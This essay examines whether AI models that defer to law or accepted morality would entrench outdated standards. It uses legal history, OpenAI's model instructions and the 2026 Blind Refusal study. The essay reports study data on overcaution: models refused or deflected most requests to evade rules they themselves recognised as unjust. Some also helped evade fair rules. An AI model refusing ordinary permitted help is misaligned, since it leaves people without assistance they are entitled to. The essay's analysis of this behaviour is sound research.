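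OpenAI wants the model to help with things that are legal, even if many people think they are wrong. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without asking the user to justify the business ethically. By the same reasoning, if such a model had existed in 1990, it should have helped a sex worker in Nuremberg with a contract that the courts would have held void, because signing it was not an offence.

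### Contested morals and political persuasion

These instructions largely rule out moral deference. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side, but if the user asks the same about slavery, it should say clearly that slavery is wrong. If a user had asked such a model in 1999 whether Café Pssst offended good morals, it would have reported what the courts and the public thought and left the conclusion to the user.

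OpenAI tells its models to argue for almost any position on request. Its examples include a three-storey limit on city buildings and the claim that Stalin was a good leader. A model following this instruction should therefore have helped Evan Wolfson with his thesis on same-sex marriage. OpenAI also tells models not to avoid a topic merely because it is controversial, because it says a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

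The default answer still leans towards accepted opinion. OpenAI wants a model to give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. Under that rule, a model answering a general question about marriage law in 1983 might have given Wolfson's view one sentence, or none. Someone also has to decide which moral questions are settled. An American company writing these instructions in 1850 might well have listed slavery as a contested question.

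Campaigners face a different obstacle because OpenAI forbids its models to write material designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. The models may write a speech for a general audience but not a letter aimed at men of a certain age and race. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. Freedom to Marry could have asked for a general essay on love and commitment, but not a leaflet aimed at older Catholics in Maine.

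This restriction applies to both sides, so following it does not mean deferring to the accepted standard. But it probably hinders challengers more, because defenders of an existing law can win without persuading anyone new.

### Testing models on rules that people may break

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, April 2026) tests what models do when a user wants to break a bad rule. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 short, informal requests for help. About 200 are controls, in which the rule is fair and the model ought to refuse. In the others, the user has one of four kinds of reason to break the rule.

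| Status of the rule | An example the researchers gave | How often models helped |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and properly applied (control) | Limits on how many people a building may hold | 4.2% |
| The authority is illegitimate | A shopkeeper wants to ignore a military junta's curfew | 32.9% |
| The content is unjust or absurd | A clerk wants to issue marriage licences that the law denies to same-sex couples | Between 22.7% and 32.9% |
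| The application is unfair | Officials fine one street vendor and ignore dozens of others without permits | Between 22.7% and 32.9% |
| The user has good reason for an exception | Tenants publicly refuse to pay a rent increase they consider unjust | 22.7% |

The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as reasoning switched on or off. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged each response without being told which model had written it. It counted a response as help only if it enabled the user to do what they had asked about. It classed every other response as either a flat refusal or a "deflection", such as sympathy, general information or a suggestion to use legal channels.

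Two people checked 200 of these judgments and agreed with almost all of them. Their agreement with GPT-5.4 was 0.89 and 0.93, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

Outside the controls, the models refused or deflected 14,650 of 19,430 requests, or 75.4%. They helped with the other 24.6%, about six times the rate for the controls, so they were not treating all rules alike. But they usually did not help, even when the rule was plainly bad.

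Some of these refusals are easy to explain, because many of the requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to disable an alarm. The researchers flagged 57.4% of the requests outside the controls for this reason. Models still refused 59.6% of the rest, and the researchers conclude that dangerous knowledge does not explain the pattern. But their figures imply that models helped with about 13% of the flagged requests and 40% of the others, so dangerous knowledge seems to explain a good part of the pattern.

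Models differed widely in how often they helped. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off helped with 7.7% of the requests outside the controls, while Grok 4 helped with 58.0%. Grok 4 also helped with 33.5% of the controls, in which users wanted to evade a good rule. All five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with less than 11% of the requests outside the controls, and switching on reasoning in the main model made almost no difference. The researchers thought Claude and Gemini did best at considering whether a rule was legitimate, but no model often helped users evade bad rules while rarely helping them evade good ones.

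### Seeing the problem and refusing anyway

The judge also recorded whether a model discussed the reason for doubting the rule. Outside the controls, models did this in 57.5% of all responses and 56.5% of refusals, which implies about 61% of the responses in which they helped. Models that discussed the reason were therefore only slightly more likely to help than models that didn't.

The human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 often credited a model with discussing the rule when it had hardly done so. The true figures are therefore probably lower. Still, many models seem to have recognised a bad rule and refused anyway.

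OpenAI's instructions would produce this result. OpenAI tells its models not to let a user's moral arguments change how they interpret higher-ranking rules, because people who want dangerous help also make moral arguments. A model that follows these instructions can agree with a user that a law is unjust but must still refuse to help break it. The instructions work as an assistance rule, whereas moral deference would make a model more likely to defend the law.

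But deference to law cannot explain all the refusals, because only about a fifth of the requests concern rules made by governments or international bodies. The rest involve authorities such as employers, landlords, schools, clubs and families. Breaking an office rule against wearing red is not illegal, and OpenAI tells its models not to refuse unless their instructions contain a reason to. Yet refusal rates were above 60% for most combinations of authority and reason, including many that involved landlords and housing associations. Sometimes the user's method, such as picking a lock, was itself illegal. In other cases, the models may have learned to be wary of rule-breaking in general.

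The researchers worry that this would reduce the advice available on getting round bad rules. People have long traded such tips in public forums, where others could find them later. If they ask a chatbot in private instead and it refuses, nobody adds to that public advice.

### The challengers the study leaves out

*Blind Refusal* covers only some of the people who change legal standards. In earlier versions of the dataset, many of the generated users asked for help drafting a complaint or consulting a lawyer. The researchers excluded such requests, which are the kind Perez, Baker or the Goodridges would have made, because they wanted to study evasion. The study also left out students like Wolfson, who only wanted to write an essay. The 75.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models refuse litigants or advocates.

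It may count some good answers as failures. If a user wants to defy a discriminatory housing rule and the model explains how to challenge it in court, the judge scores the answer as a deflection, though it could be the most useful answer for someone who wants the rule struck down.

The 22.7% figure covers the whole group of justified exceptions. Some of these are acts of civil disobedience, such as the tenants' refusal to pay more rent, but the group also includes a pedestrian jaywalking across an empty street at 2 a.m. and a hiker trespassing because a flood has washed out the trail. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how models would treat King.

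The way the researchers chose the injustices is a more serious problem. They kept a request only if an AI model playing a "reasonable judge" found that a politically moderate, impartial person would immediately agree that the user had a case. This was sensible, since otherwise a critic could say that the models were right to refuse. But people who challenge an accepted standard usually face moderate, impartial people who disagree with them.

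The example of the clerk who wants to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples passes this filter because many people in 2026 would call the law she wants to break plainly unjust. In February 2004, when San Francisco's clerks issued such licences, most Americans opposed same-sex marriage, and the filter would probably have rejected the example. A 1986 version of the study would probably have excluded Georgia's sodomy law too. The test therefore measures whether models help people resist rules that public opinion has already turned against. A model could score perfectly and still refuse to help the next group whose cause most people reject.

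The results cover models from early 2026. OpenAI introduced a newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July, according to its release notes. The researchers sent each request without the background instructions that companies usually add in their own apps, so a ChatGPT user might have got different answers even in April.

### Deference or worry about legal advice?

A model may also refuse to help a litigant challenge a law because its developer fears breaking the rules on practising law or being blamed for bad advice, whatever the developer's staff think of her cause. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, and advising someone on her own case often counts as practice.

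OpenAI tells its models to answer legal, medical and financial questions with information and a short disclaimer, but not with the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. Just telling the user to see a professional is not enough. In one of OpenAI's examples of a bad answer, the model tells a would-be investor that it is not a licensed adviser and then offers only generalities.

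Under this instruction, a model could have told Richard Baker in 1970 what *Loving* held, that no state's highest court had ordered a marriage licence for a same-sex couple, and how a loss might harm other couples. It should not have told him whether to sue. Drafting his complaint is harder to classify, because the model would only be writing a document, but choosing the claims for a particular client is much of what a lawyer does.

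OpenAI lets other developers override this instruction, but not the ban on facilitating illicit behaviour. A legal aid office could build a tool on OpenAI's model and tell it to give full advice for a lawyer to check. Someone without a lawyer, using only ChatGPT, would get a more cautious answer.

*Blind Refusal* cannot distinguish responses caused by worry about giving legal advice from those caused by deference to the rule, because it counts any suggestion to see a lawyer as a deflection. The judge also recorded whether each response mentioned a harm other than breaking the rule, such as physical danger or legal trouble for the user. It found such a mention in about 70% of unhelpful responses, but the researchers think this figure is an overestimate.

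Paired requests would better show whether a model's reluctance comes from caution about legal advice or from moral standards that match the courts'. One user could ask for a complaint against a statute that punishes private conduct most people condemn, and another for a complaint against a zoning rule that nobody feels strongly about. The legal questions should be about equally difficult. A model that is cautious about legal advice should be equally reluctant with both, while one whose moral standards match the courts' should resist only the first. Researchers could then request essays against the same two laws. Nobody needs a licence to write an essay, so if a model wrote the one on zoning and refused the other, caution about legal advice could not explain the refusal.

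## Would deferring AI have kept the old standards in place?

An AI's refusal affects the law only if it stops a challenge that would otherwise have gone ahead and made a difference. Nobody can rerun the 1960s with chatbots, so the claim that deferring AI would have kept the old standards in place depends on an argument with five premises:

1. Courts revise a moral standard only when someone challenges it.
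2. Challengers need help of the kind that AI now gives.
3. An AI that deferred to the law would refuse them that help.
4. They would find no adequate substitute.
5. The good that these challengers would have done outweighs the harm that bad challengers would have done with the same help.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

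### Reform without a lawsuit

Courts wait for a challenger almost by definition, because judges decide the cases that people bring them. Legislatures can act without one, and they passed some of the earliest reforms of sodomy laws.

In 1954, after scandals involving several prominent men, the British government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden, a university vice-chancellor, to review the laws on homosexuality and prostitution. In 1957 the committee recommended legalising private sex between consenting men over 21 and tightening controls on street prostitution. Parliament enacted the stricter controls in 1959 but did not adopt the recommendation on homosexuality until 1967, as The National Archives' *The long road to reform* recounts.

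Parliament passed the Sexual Offences Act in 1967 without a test case forcing it to act. The Homosexual Law Reform Society, which began on May 12, 1958, according to The National Archives' *Sexual Offences Act*, had put pressure on the government. UK Parliament lists debates on bills that individual members introduced in 1960, 1962 and 1966. The Act covered only England and Wales. History & Policy's *Wolfenden and beyond* dates the change to 1980 in Scotland and 1982 in Northern Ireland, where it came after Jeffrey Dudgeon won his case in Strasbourg.

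Parliament could change the law without a lawsuit, but people still had to argue for the change. One of the committee's witnesses, the journalist Peter Wildeblood, had gone to prison for homosexual offences and told its members that he was homosexual. Giving evidence and petitioning ministers were lawful, so of the four rules, only moral deference would have made an AI refuse to help with them.

The report also set off a debate about whether the law should enforce morality. The judge Patrick Devlin argued in a 1959 lecture that a society needs a shared morality and may use the criminal law to protect it. His test for that morality was what an ordinary juror thought, which is close to the German decency formula. H.L.A. Hart replied by distinguishing "positive morality", which a society actually accepts, from "critical morality", the principles people use to judge what their society accepts.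 An AI following the moral-deference rule would have positive morality but no principles for criticising it.

Illinois repealed its sodomy law six years before the English reform and with much less argument. In 1955 the Illinois and Chicago bar associations formed a joint committee to rewrite the state's criminal code. Windy City Times (2009) describes open hearings around the state, a 318-page book of proposals by the end of 1960, and more hearings in the legislature in 1961. Most of the controversy was about other provisions, such as moving sentencing from juries to judges. The old sodomy law carried one to ten years in prison. It also permanently barred offenders from voting, holding public office and serving on juries, as Dorfman notes in *Sodomy Law Changed*.

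The governor signed the new code on July 28, 1961, and the newspapers printed little about the repeal. WILL's *Illinois History Minutes* credits James Jones, an Episcopal priest, and Paul Goldman, a Chicago lawyer, with lobbying for it. Goldman, who was straight, took up the cause after finding the suicide note of his gay law-school roommate.

Idaho passed a similar revision, but according to the ACLU's *Early Repeal of Sodomy Laws*, the legislature repealed the entire package when it discovered that it had repealed the sodomy law. An AI could have led Illinois to do the same without refusing anybody. If every legislator had asked it to summarise the 318 pages, a good summary would have mentioned the sodomy law.

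The premise about courts is therefore true but too narrow. A better premise would be that the law's moral standards rarely change unless somebody argues against them. If that is true, an AI that refuses to help advocates could do more damage than one that refuses only to help people break the law.

People who break a law without arguing against it may also help to change it. Schneier (2013), in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, quoted an essay about Minnesota, where Baker and McConnell had sued. The state had a sodomy law until 2001 and legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. The essay argued that if the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, the state would probably never have legalised same-sex marriage, because nobody would have seen a same-sex relationship. One of Schneier's readers replied that people could have tried it somewhere else.

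An AI that won't book a room for two men is a much weaker obstacle than a police force that catches everyone. Still, O'Keefe and colleagues, in the workshop proceedings, compare automated compliance to perfect enforcement and worry that rarely enforced rules might begin to have effects that legislators never intended. Günther (2026) argues in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that if machines do the complying, people may lose the habit of judging rules, and with it the ability to criticise them. He offers no measurements, and a chatbot that refuses some requests still leaves people plenty of rules to judge.

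### How much did the lawsuits achieve?

If lawsuits achieve little, an AI does little harm by blocking them. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg made the best-known case for doubting that lawsuits achieve much. He argued that courts seldom produce social change by themselves, because they depend on other officials to carry out their rulings.

Rosenberg's main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Ten years later, only about 1% of Black children in the eleven southern states attended school with white children. The figure rose quickly after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools, and exceeded 90% by 1972–73. He also found no sustained increase in press coverage of civil rights after *Brown*. In a later edition he extended the argument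 to same-sex marriage, where early court wins led many states to ban it.

The legal historian Michael Klarman thinks *Brown* mattered, though largely through the reaction against it. In a 1994 article, he argued that the ruling helped hard-line segregationists win office across the South. When police in Birmingham used dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators in 1963, television audiences elsewhere were appalled, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the next year. In *From the Closet to the Altar* (2013), he found a backlash against marriage rulings as well. Thirteen states amended their constitutions to ban same-sex marriage in 2004, after *Goodridge*, and in 2010 Iowa voters removed three of the judges who had ruled for same-sex couples. But he also credited the lawsuits with getting people to discuss a subject they had hardly considered.

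One reply to Rosenberg is that his own figures are consistent with the courts having had an effect. The share of Black children in mixed southern schools rose from about 32% in 1968–69 to 86% in 1970–71, after the Supreme Court ordered districts to desegregate at once. Congress had also been enforcing a principle that *Brown* established. Another reply is that lawsuits can help a movement outside the courtroom. In *Rights at Work* (1994), Michael McCann studied campaigns for equal pay and found that suits helped activists recruit members and bargain with employers, even when the courts gave them little.

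The evidence for a backlash in public opinion is weaker than the evidence for one in voting. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, looked for an opinion backlash in experiments and around the Supreme Court's 2013 marriage rulings, and found none. A court win can mobilise people who already oppose a change without making anyone else oppose it.

It would be a mistake to conclude from Rosenberg that refusals are harmless.

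If he is right, change comes mostly through persuasion and legislation, and an AI that refused to help with essays and petitions would obstruct both. Klarman gives the largest role to the Birmingham demonstrators, and the own-conduct and assistance rules would have stopped an AI from planning their march.

### Help that people already lack

Every challenger in this history managed without AI. Perez had a lawyer, Wolfson had a library, and the Birmingham marchers had churches and telephones. The premise that challengers need AI is therefore a claim about future challengers, and it is most plausible for those who can't afford a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got little or no help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

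This figure supports the premise, but it also limits what a refusal can take away. If an AI turns down a woman who could never have afforded a lawyer, she is no worse off than before and loses only the help a more willing AI would have given her. To preserve an old standard that would otherwise have fallen, deferring AI has to displace help that people used to get, as when a legal aid office replaces its staff with a chatbot.

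The AI would refuse to help litigants and advocates only under moral deference. The own-conduct and assistance rules would mainly affect people planning to break the law, such as Griswold and King. Current models often refuse more than these rules require when users want to evade a rule, but nobody has shown that they also do this to litigants and advocates.

### Many lawyers or a few models

Lambda Legal declined the Hawaii couples' case, and Dan Foley took it. A client turned down by one lawyer can ask another, and lawyers differ in their politics, ambitions and need for work. If each lawyer independently had a 10% chance of accepting an unpopular case, a client who asked ten would have a 65% chance of finding one who would take it. Asking the same model ten times would help much less, although rewording the request might help.

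Lawyers don't decide independently which cases to take, though. In the early 1960s only a handful of lawyers in Mississippi took civil-rights cases, and the others had similar reasons to refuse them. AI models from different companies vary widely in what they refuse, and some capable models are free to download and modify, so a challenger refused by one model can currently turn to another.

That could change if governments required every agent to be law-following. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss chips that would run only certified agents, and government agents that would refuse to deal with uncertified ones. They present these only as possibilities, and ask whether the First Amendment would permit a ban on advising people about lawbreaking. If such measures applied to everyone and the certificate required an assistance rule, someone in Griswold's position could not switch to another model.

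Even without any refusals, people who all consult the same model may come to think alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically. Each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with random error, and combines her measurements with an AI's estimate, which is based on what everybody believes. She treats that estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her own belief, so she counts her belief twice. The AI then learns from these updated beliefs, and the mistake compounds.

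Suppose there are *n* people. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of *a*, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of *b*, where 1 means as much weight as her own. If *n* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value. Otherwise it reaches the true one. With 100 people, the group fails if both weights are even slightly above 0.1.

Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people and an adviser. On one question about the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people began in two camps and held nearly the same view after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, the range of ideas in users' messages fell after some new versions came out. In other cases it rose, and the researchers think this may be because people had learned to use the models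 more widely.

The mathematical model describes a real danger for courts that look to public opinion. If the fifty organisations that the Berlin court wrote to in the café case had all drafted their replies with the same AI, the judges might have received the AI's answer fifty times and taken it for a consensus. But moral questions are not measurements, and the mathematical model leaves out people who check the AI's answers against other sources. It also doesn't predict that the old standard would survive, since the group could settle on any error.

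### Does the law update the AI?

Defenders of law-following AI reply that the AI's target updates "automatically", as Kolt and colleagues put it, when the law changes. An AI that refused to help Griswold in 1961 would have helped her successors after the Supreme Court ruled in 1965. On this view, the AI can't lock in old standards because it has no standard of its own.

The reply is right about what happens after the law changes. But as an answer to the lock-in argument it is partly circular, because it assumes the change will happen, and challengers help cause the change. The AI would have helped Griswold's successors only because she had opened her clinic without it. If the AI had stopped her, there might have been no 1965 ruling to follow.

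The reply is more circular the more challengers rely on the AI. Suppose winning challenges arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and the AI refuses to help with any of them. If half of them would never happen without its help, the expected wait for the next win doubles. If nine in ten depend on it, the wait is ten times as long. The law still changes in both cases, so the refusal delays change rather than locking in the old standards, though a delay of several decades can last the rest of a challenger's life.

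The updating also takes work. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that developers will have to refresh the legal materials an AI uses and the tests they give it. This is manageable for an AI that looks up statutes before it acts, but harder with moral deference, because a model trained on a century of judgments condemning some conduct may keep condemning it after a court overrules the last of them. In 2004, *Lawrence* was a single decision set against a great many older ones that condemned sodomy.

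Kolt and colleagues also raise the case of a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through democratic politics. An AI that defers to the law until it changes could keep following this one for a long time.

### Human rights as the standard

Kolt and colleagues suggest aligning AI with international human rights when laws are unjust. This would have helped Dudgeon's and Toonen's successors, whose governments lagged behind the treaties they had signed. But international bodies have their own accepted morality, which has not always been ahead of national law.

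| Standard | A domestic change | What international bodies said |
|---|---|---|
| Sodomy laws | Illinois, 1961; England and Wales, 1967 | The European Commission of Human Rights rejected a German man's complaint in 1955; the European Court found a violation in 1981 |
| Same-sex marriage | Massachusetts, 2003 | The UN Human Rights Committee found no right to it in 2002, and the European Court found none in 2010 |
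| Prostitution contracts | Germany, 2001 | A 1949 UN convention calls prostitution incompatible with human dignity |

An AI that followed these human rights bodies would not have helped Günter R. in 1957, would have sided against the Goodridges in 2003, and might have invoked Weigmann's own dignity against her. Its standard would have been ahead of Tasmania's law but behind that of Massachusetts. Human rights law also changes because people like Dudgeon bring complaints, so the AI would still depend on them to correct its standard.

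The proposal is more useful as a minimum standard. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a law-following AI could help an autocracy repress people by preventing resistance or reporting dissidents. A treaty against torture and arbitrary detention would give such an AI grounds to refuse, even if the treaty offered no useful guidance on marriage.

### Carrie Buck's test case

Many readers now think most of the challengers in this history were right, partly because the challengers' victories changed what people think. A fair sample would make refusal look less bad, because it would include movements that used the same methods for causes that are now notorious.

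In the early twentieth century, American eugenicists wanted states to sterilise people they considered unfit to have children. Several courts struck down sterilisation laws between 1913 and 1921. The eugenicist Harry Laughlin responded by publishing a model statute designed to survive in court, and Virginia passed a version of it in 1924. The directors of a state institution then chose a teenage inmate, Carrie Buck, for a test case. The Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in an opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

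Laughlin's campaign for sterilisation had much in common with the later one against sodomy laws, including a model statute, sympathetic legislators and a carefully chosen case. An AI that took its morality from the court rulings of 1921 might have refused to help him, and most people today would be glad. But after 1927 the same AI would have accepted sterilisation and might have refused to help the next person who fought it.

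No one can reliably count the good and bad challengers, since the count depends on present opinion and leaves out the many who lost and were forgotten. The effects of an AI's help are easier to compare. A bad legal complaint or essay does nothing until a judge, a legislature or the public accepts it, and opponents can answer it first, whereas a breach of the law can hurt somebody before anyone can object. An AI therefore has a much stronger case for refusing to help with breaches than with lawsuits and arguments.

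*Buck v. Bell* is a hard case for this view because Buck's lawyer barely defended her. Paul Lombardo shows in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (2008) that the lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had been a director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her and called no witnesses on her behalf. The court never heard that she had become pregnant through rape. If an AI had refused to help Laughlin, Buck would still have had the same lawyer. If she had been allowed to use an AI that was willing to help either side, it could have told her what Whitehead was failing to do.
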